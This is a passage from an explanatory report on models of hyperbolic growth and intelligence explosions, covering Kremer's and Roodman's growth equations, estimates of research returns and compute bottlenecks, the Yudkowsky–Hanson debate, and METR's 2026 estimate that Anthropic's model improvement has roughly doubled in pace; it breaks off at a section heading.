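| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2026 | 205 (1 January) | 8.3 (October) |

Demographers disliked the paper. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts a report from Science, describes their objection that a population cannot double faster than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. One critic, Harold Dorn, predicted that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, but the formula did well for about thirty years.

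Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). But the population had started out slightly above the curve, so it took more than two decades of slowing growth to fall below it. Umpleby's bibliography lists a 1987 item in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", published nearly twenty years after the growth rate peaked. A total can evidently stay on a runaway curve long after the process that produced the curve has stopped, so a graph of totals may still seem to point to a singularity.

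The formula failed because people had fewer children. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster did not allow for this is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ended by calling for global birth control. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that a stable population would require about half the 1960 birth rate, and they discussed using taxes and legislation to achieve it. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, though the decline happened mostly without such taxes.

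### Why more people meant faster growth

Von Foerster and his co-authors expected human populations to grow faster as they got larger, because people can talk, cooperate and copy one another's inventions. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth, but a larger human population may get better at keeping itself alive. Kremer gave this an economic basis. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

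Economists write the process as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of people looking for ideas, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ measures how much extra people add. At 1, doubling the searchers doubles the yearly improvement, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas are running out.

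If φ is below 1 and L never changes, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If L instead grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into ordinary exponential growth at a rate of λn/(1 − φ) a year.

If L rises in proportion to A because better farming feeds more people, substituting A for L makes dA/dt proportional to A^(λ+φ). Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is more than 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and growth is hyperbolic.

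The growth rate of A, g, is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so g itself grows at the rate (λ + φ − 1)g. That gives dg/dt = (λ + φ − 1)g², which means that 1/g falls by a constant λ + φ − 1 every year. The blow-up comes when 1/g reaches zero and g becomes infinite.

If λ + φ = 1.5 and growth starts at 2% a year, then 1/g starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 a year, so it reaches zero after 100 years.

| Years from start | Growth rate per year | Technology, compared with start |
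| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 times |
| 75 | 8% | 16 times |
| 90 | 20% | 100 times |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 times |

Growth runs away only if L keeps responding to better technology. Suppose that λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, and that in year 75 technological progress stops leading people to have more children. From then on, 1/g rises by 0.5 a year instead of falling. By year 100, when growth would otherwise have become infinite, it is back down to 4%.

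### What Kremer and Roodman found

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates that go back a million years. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. In these estimates, growth accelerated long before modern industry, averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. Three other sets of estimates showed a similar pattern.

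Most of the early numbers are educated guesses, but Kremer argued that random errors would hide the pattern rather than create it. If someone underestimates the population at one date, growth to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of the pattern. He also argued that the historians who compiled his main series thought of population as levelling off between great inventions, so any bias of theirs would have worked against his finding.

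Kremer's second test compares five regions that rising seas cut off from each other when the ice age ended around 10,000 BC. They were the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. He put the odds of the five regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 120. But larger regions also have more plants and animals to domesticate, so the ranking does not prove that the number of inventors explains it.

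Separate evidence supports the other half of the mechanism, that better technology led to more people. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology significantly raised population density but not living standards.

Kremer's model also explains why the runaway ended. Eventually technology improves faster than people can multiply, and income per head rises. Above some level of income, people choose to have fewer children. Kremer worked out values of 6/5 for λ and 2/5 for φ from the historical pattern and modern growth rates. With those values, the same equation gives accelerating growth while population follows technology, steady growth of 2% a year when population grows by 1%, and dwindling growth when population stops growing. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, likewise concluded that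 this kind of theory, together with the fall in birth rates, can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the last 150 years.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled the value of everything the world produces in a year, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He used economic output rather than population because he thought it was a better measure of the capacity to innovate. He borrowed mathematics from finance so that random shocks such as the Black Death could alter all later output in the model. He estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so a doubling of the economy speeds up its growth by about 46%.

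When the model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That chance assumes the model is right, and there are good reasons to think it isn't, at least for recent history. Under the rule for 1/g, ignoring random shocks, output would explode in 2047 only if the world economy were already growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year, and at that rate the same rule gives a date around 2069.

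Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range or above it, while all four data points since 1990 were low compared with the predictions. For income per head in France, which stood in for the most advanced economies, the results were absurd, with the typical simulated history exploding by 6600 BCE. So a single smooth curve misses both the industrial revolution and the steady growth that followed it. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had proposed an alternative model of history as a series of exponential growth phases, each much faster than the last. He extrapolated that the economy in the next phase would double in a matter of days.

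Nobody thinks output will become infinite. Roodman noted that the economy runs on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the human system is less stable than standard growth theory suggests and could either take off or collapse. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point and that nobody should ponder this for long. In the commenter's view, Kremer had already explained the break, so no paradox remained.

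The comment is persuasive about population. Roodman's evidence for a feedback between size and growth is still good, but his model's predictions were too low for the nineteenth century and too high for recent decades, so it is a poor way to estimate when a singularity would occur.

### Accelerating returns and chosen milestones

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each advance helps produce the next, and it does not depend on population. In The Futurist, he said the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which would make progress in 2026 about six times as fast as in 2000. Economic output has not accelerated like that. Roodman reports that income per head in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by about 1.7% a year.

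Output misses a good deal of innovation, such as free software, so Kurzweil could reply that it is a bad measure. He would then need another, and the usual one is a list of milestones that come closer and closer together. Such lists are easy to produce. In 1947 François Meyer picked four upswings in human history, at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are 3,950, about 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times the one before. If the series continued, infinitely many upswings would occur before about 2180. But this result depends on Meyer's choice of dates, and someone who counted writing or the printing press would get a different one. People also remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list compiled in any century will tend to show milestones becoming more frequent towards that century.

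Another objection is that growth in a limited environment usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens out. The two can't be distinguished from early data. A defender of Kurzweil can reply that when one technology levels off, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. This has long been true of computing, but it is not a law. World population growth kept accelerating through several technological revolutions before the acceleration stopped.

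There is also direct evidence that progress does not feed itself. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find, because the returns to research spending have fallen over the last century. Roodman gave the example of Moore's law, which has become more expensive to keep up. In the equation above, this means φ is below 1. With Kremer's values, the number of researchers has to rise by about 41% for every doubling of technology just to keep growth steady. Roodman did not think this contradicted the long acceleration, because a growing supply of inventors and capital can more than make up for harder problems. He also found no clear sign that ideas had been getting harder to find over all of history, as opposed to the last 50 years.

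Income per head in the United States kept growing at much the same pace while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, which fits this account badly. Income growth probably held up because a rising share of people went into research, in America and elsewhere. That can make up for slower population growth for a long time but not forever, since the share cannot pass 100%.

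### Whether the new minds would have to be superhuman

If this account is right, runaway growth stopped because the supply of minds stopped growing with the economy. Alexander made this argument in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). Industry could not turn money into researchers as quickly as it could turn money into machines, but AI might make that possible. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of Roodman's colleagues, states more generally that growth can accelerate without limit if more output leads to more people, even when ideas get harder to find. An AI system that does a researcher's job counts as a person for this purpose.

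The equation doesn't require these researchers to be cleverer than human ones. If a company runs copies of a human-level artificial researcher and spends its income on more computers, L rises with output again, as it did when better farming fed more people. With Kremer's values, growth then becomes hyperbolic. The nine-month limit on doubling would no longer apply, although chip factories and power stations take time to build.

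Superhuman ability has a weaker effect if the number of researchers doesn't also grow faster. If every researcher suddenly became twice as productive, δ would double while L kept growing at its old rate. The rate of progress would double at first, then gradually return to its old level. With φ at 2/5, technology would end up about three times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but not a runaway. For a runaway, ability would have to keep rising as technology improved, which happens if AI systems do the research that improves AI.

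This counts against Vinge's claim that superhuman minds are essential, unless a large enough crowd of ordinary minds qualifies as superhuman. But the equation assumes that more researchers can substitute for better ones, so that ten average researchers are as good as one who is ten times as productive. That may be close to the truth for testing thousands of drug candidates. Adding researchers won't help much if a problem is beyond every one of them.

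Economists' usual objection to a runaway driven by AI is that thinking is only one ingredient of production. Suppose AI instantly does the work that used to take up 90% of a research project's time, while the rest, such as clinical trials, construction or getting permission, takes as long as before. The project then goes ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI can speed it up. Growth would jump and then depend on whatever was still slow, just as it came to depend on the number of people once they stopped having larger families.

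How serious this is depends on how easily the plentiful ingredient can replace the scarce one. Roodman's theoretical model included a fixed stock of natural resources, and output exploded anyway, because more of everything else could make up for scarce resources. If every product needed a fixed amount of some scarce resource, that resource would limit total output. Long-run data don't help much in choosing between these assumptions for AI, because human labour has never been so plentiful that everything else became the bottleneck. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. To sustain that, AI would have to speed up mining, building and manufacturing as well as research.

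## Theoretical models of AI that improves AI

In Kremer's model, better technology fed more people, who then improved technology further. Good's intelligence explosion puts machines in the place of the people. His argument takes only three sentences, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes in full. As premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can outdo any person at every intellectual activity.
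2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So human intelligence would fall far behind.

The steps in Good's argument before its conclusion are fairly secure. If people designed the first such machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it, and the same goes for each successor. Although Good compared the machine with a single person and thousands of people work on AI, many copies of the machine could presumably make up for the difference.

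The conclusion is less secure, because improvements can continue forever and still add up to only a small gain. Suppose intelligence can be measured as a number, and the first successor is 10% more intelligent than its designer. If each later percentage gain is half the one before, no successor is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer. If every generation gains 10%, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original.

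The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. He allowed that "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to go ahead, could prevent this.

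Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ assumes that people will build AI by a method they can keep extending. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but it offers no obvious way to go further. His step from AI+ to AI++ assumes what he called the proportionality thesis, which in the version Yudkowsky quotes says that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers rightly called this the key issue. The meaning of "intelligence" doesn't guarantee it, because designing a better mind might get harder faster than the designers get better.

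### Turning the premise into an equation

Economists make the question easier to analyze by modeling software efficiency, S, instead of intelligence. S is the amount of AI work that a given stock of computers can do. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

To double S, total research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, each doubling of S also doubles the number of artificial researchers, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. Equivalently, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r).

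If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 40 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 months | 75 months | 110 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 years | 53 years | Never |

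Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 2, all the doublings after the tenth happen in the last few weeks. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, even though AI does all the work. At r = 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. This case is the model's closest counterpart to Chalmers's thesis.

In terms of the growth equation that fits population history, r is λ/(1 − φ), so r is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. Kremer's values give an r of 2, though for technology in general rather than for AI software.

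The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model like this in 1985, which Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Solomonoff supposed that AI took over the work of keeping Moore's law going. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, AI researchers running on the faster computers would need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, so its result is the limit that the table approaches as r becomes very large.

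### What stops the curve

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. He lists several limits, including those set by the best possible chips, the best possible algorithms for a given kind of AI, and the information in the training data.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches effective limits. That is about 43 doublings, and at r = 2 the forty-third would take 15 seconds. In comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper he wrote with Thomas Houlden, Davidson called his estimates of the limits "especially speculative", since they rest partly on people's guesses. Wherever the limits are, the model would stop describing real research long before doublings became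 that fast.

Ord thinks a limit on speed is particularly likely. He calls the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, from one AI system to its improved successor, the *generation time*. Davidson and colleagues put the time to train a new leading model at about three months. At r = 2, doublings take less time than that after about 34 months, when software is 32 times as efficient as at the start. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought several doublings at once, but it could not become infinite, because only a limited number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

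Ord proves that a growth curve can become vertical only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Even small gains per generation are then enough, provided the total keeps growing without limit. He considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace people in the development process, then become exponential at a fast rate set by the machines' speed, and eventually level off.

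So accelerating growth need not lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense. Growth could be 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on forever, without reaching infinity at any date. But Ord points out that even AI research running at a constant ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress every year, which might well be too fast for people to control.

### Estimates of r

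Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, usually over a period when people did nearly all the research. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of those growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, gives an r of 1.07.

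He compared this with earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gave only a range, based on doubling times in several fields. Davidson and Houlden relied on computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues (2024) used chess programs. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for language models and computer vision.

| Source | Based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
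| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

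A bigger problem is that measurements of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten or more. In Tadepalli's preferred source, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. With his figure for staff, that alone would give an r of about 1.4. For another of his sources, researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 depended on the models getting bigger. The rest came to 2.6-fold over the whole period, which would make r about 0.1.

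The low figure should get more weight than it does in a pooled average, because the thought experiment holds hardware fixed. If better algorithms mostly help on bigger computers, artificial researchers without bigger computers will find much less to improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a more hopeful reading. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they knew large computers were coming, and they might have found other kinds if hardware had not improved.

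Like the growth equation, the simple model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli relaxes this assumption by separating efficiency from *capability*, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. He shows that a runaway needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

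His central estimate for capability is 3.45 on the same scale, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the likely bottleneck. When he drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It mainly shows that we cannot tell from the data which side of the threshold we are on.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the threshold differently, by asking how much a better model has to speed up research for progress to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their rough calculation, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research at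 least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain at about 9% a point by spreading a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points gained since early 2025. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the true average further below the threshold. But an average hides any recent rise. If the whole speed-up had come with the last eight points, the gain would have been 19% a point. They agree that the effect is probably growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

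### Three feedback loops

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and anything else that makes AI better without new chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to make each chip more powerful. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips, and eventually handle every step from mining the raw materials onwards.

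They expect AI to take over these jobs in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can watch their own staff do it. Chip design relies more on specialists who pass their knowledge on in person, and testing the designs involves physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robots. The delay before an improvement can be used increases in the same order. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that an AI company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

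Since the earlier loops would keep running when the later ones start, Davidson and colleagues describe three possible explosions:

| Explosion | Loops it needs | Main delay | Extra room before physical limits | Chance that progress accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Software | About 3 months to train a model | 10^13 times | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to produce new chips in quantity | A further 10^6 times | About 75% |
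| Full-stack | All three | Years to build factories | A further 10^5 times, or 10^14 with the sun's energy captured in space | About 90% |

These probabilities are the researchers' own judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table partly because each explosion can draw on more loops than the one before, and partly because the hardware loops look stronger in themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the chip technology loop a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, and the chip production loop 80%. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots makes the loop accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder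 to get.

Hardware improvements could therefore still cause an intelligence explosion if software improvements alone did not, but it would be slower and many more people would notice. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power among those who own the chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. An explosion that needed new factories would involve many more companies and countries.

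### The compute bottleneck

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. A million artificial researchers sharing the computing power used by a few thousand human researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour. If the two have equal weights, research effort F is

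F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can stand in for computing power. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to

F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

When K and L are both 1, F is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises F to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As labour grows without limit, 1/L approaches 0 and F approaches 2, so even an unlimited number of researchers on fixed hardware would only double the pace.

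If σ is below 1, extra labour can help only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion is then possible only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of humans would eventually cause one. They find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, there is no such limit, and whether an explosion happens depends on r, as before.

The ceiling on research speed can still be so high that "bottleneck" is an odd word for it. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which allows a 16-fold speedup at an elasticity (σ) of 0.8 and a 512-fold speedup at 0.9.

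To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to this by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which leaves a software explosion possible.

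But cutting-edge models also became much larger over those years, and a test on a tiny model may not show what will work in a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing computing power with the number of experiments close to the size of the latest models. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate for σ fell to −0.10, a value the theoretical model doesn't allow, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

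Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need computing power in general or experiments at full scale. The data are too weak to show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing. They assumed it was always a third of the computing power spent on training, which implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. They acknowledge that if this number did change, the lower estimate could be badly wrong.

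Work from 2026 has not resolved this. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 from an existing model of AI and the economy, but it describes how well research tasks can replace one another. If AI did 90% of the tasks with unlimited capacity, research could go at most ten times as fast at a σ of zero, and about 370 times as fast at 0.61. His model leaves out experimental computing, so his figure is not evidence of how strong the bottleneck is. An earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed a σ of 1.

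Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have always reduced the computation needed for experiments and training, so the same hardware could run more and more of them. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but Whitfill and Wu note that the number of full-scale experiments stays the same if the models under study grow as fast as the algorithms improve. A better reply is that researchers could learn to do without full-scale experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the size is good enough, a thousand of them fit on the same hardware. A one-time gain like that only raises the limit that hardware sets on progress, but AI systems that kept getting better at learning from small tests could keep raising it.

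Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also find that an explosion can happen despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In their model, economic growth funds further research, so the hardware does not have to stay fixed.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a different problem that more hardware would not solve. However many engineers a robot factory hires, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. A large group also has to divide the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results. Trammell's model therefore includes the technology for working in parallel, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers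 grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion comes later, or AI research becomes faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but argues that an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish this.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky posed much the same problem in 2013 when he asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. He illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out late, and without that delay the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of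 a second. The delay, like Ord's generation time, affects the speed of growth even when the multiplication factor stays the same.

Yudkowsky then described three scenarios. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one would. People do not find such AI worth building. That part now looks wrong, since AI companies devote a rapidly growing share of their own computing power to AI programmers.

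He attributes the "intelligence combustion" scenario to Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In this scenario, the world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Replacing brains with chips gives no obvious reason for that to change. One AI system would be tiny compared with an economy of seven billion people, so its progress would depend mostly on everyone else's research. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, Hanson had argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, which spread as people trade and copy them, so a single project is unlikely to leave the world behind. Hanson still expected growth to become very fast, with the world economy eventually doubling in between a month and a year.

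Yudkowsky argued for an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so history shows progress without the most important feedback loop. He also appealed to evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better minds do not get drastically harder to make. He admitted that this was greatly oversimplified. It is also indirect evidence at best, because improvements that evolve easily may be hard to engineer, and vice versa.

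So far, events have fitted Hanson's account better in one important respect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and AI companies have paid for it largely with outside investment. An AI system that depends on new chips, power stations and investors cannot improve independently of the rest of the economy. But Yudkowsky would be proved right if artificial researchers could keep improving software on hardware that a company already owns, because they would then need very little from anyone else. Which account is right therefore depends largely on the values of r and σ.

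### What the models can and cannot show

The models show that Good was wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Progress could slow down even with AI doing all AI research, if r is below 1 or experiments become the bottleneck. They also show what to measure. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than all his other inputs together. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times.

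These models are much less useful for recognising an explosion once it starts. Ord shows that whether a curve becomes vertical depends on its whole future course, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, similarly argues that several generations of real gains in experiments do not imply that the gains will keep compounding. The power-law equation avoids this problem only by assuming that r never changes.

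Ord calls the standard model a "labour explosion" because it describes growth in the amount of AI work per computer, not in intelligence. To connect the two, Davidson and Houlden use a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He suggested that a millionfold gain in efficiency might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The number of copies and their speed follow from how one spends the computing power, but the extra capability is a guess about what better software would do.

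Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop might improve only the skills it uses. AI could improve quickly at optimising algorithms, and at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. Such a system could transform AI research without exceeding the best humans in virtually all domains.

On the other hand, most of these models leave out the possibility that mattered most to Good, that AI could have better judgement than any human. In Tadepalli's model, an AI system that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as a more efficient worker. If superhuman judgement lets a few researchers find what a million ordinary ones would miss, progress could be faster than any of these estimates suggest. An r above 1 would therefore be good evidence that AI could produce a vast artificial workforce, but whether that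 workforce could design minds much better than its own would still depend on Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

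## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up the research that produces better AI, and the effect has to keep growing from one generation to the next. The most thorough check on whether this has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

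### How METR reached its estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. The data also included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team neither asked nor got the chance to try the unreleased models.

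The main calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index like this has no natural unit, so whether five points near the top is as large a gain as five points lower down depends on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier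 scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

The newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

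Most of the team settled on a factor of about two, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

### Why METR credits AI, and what nobody can check

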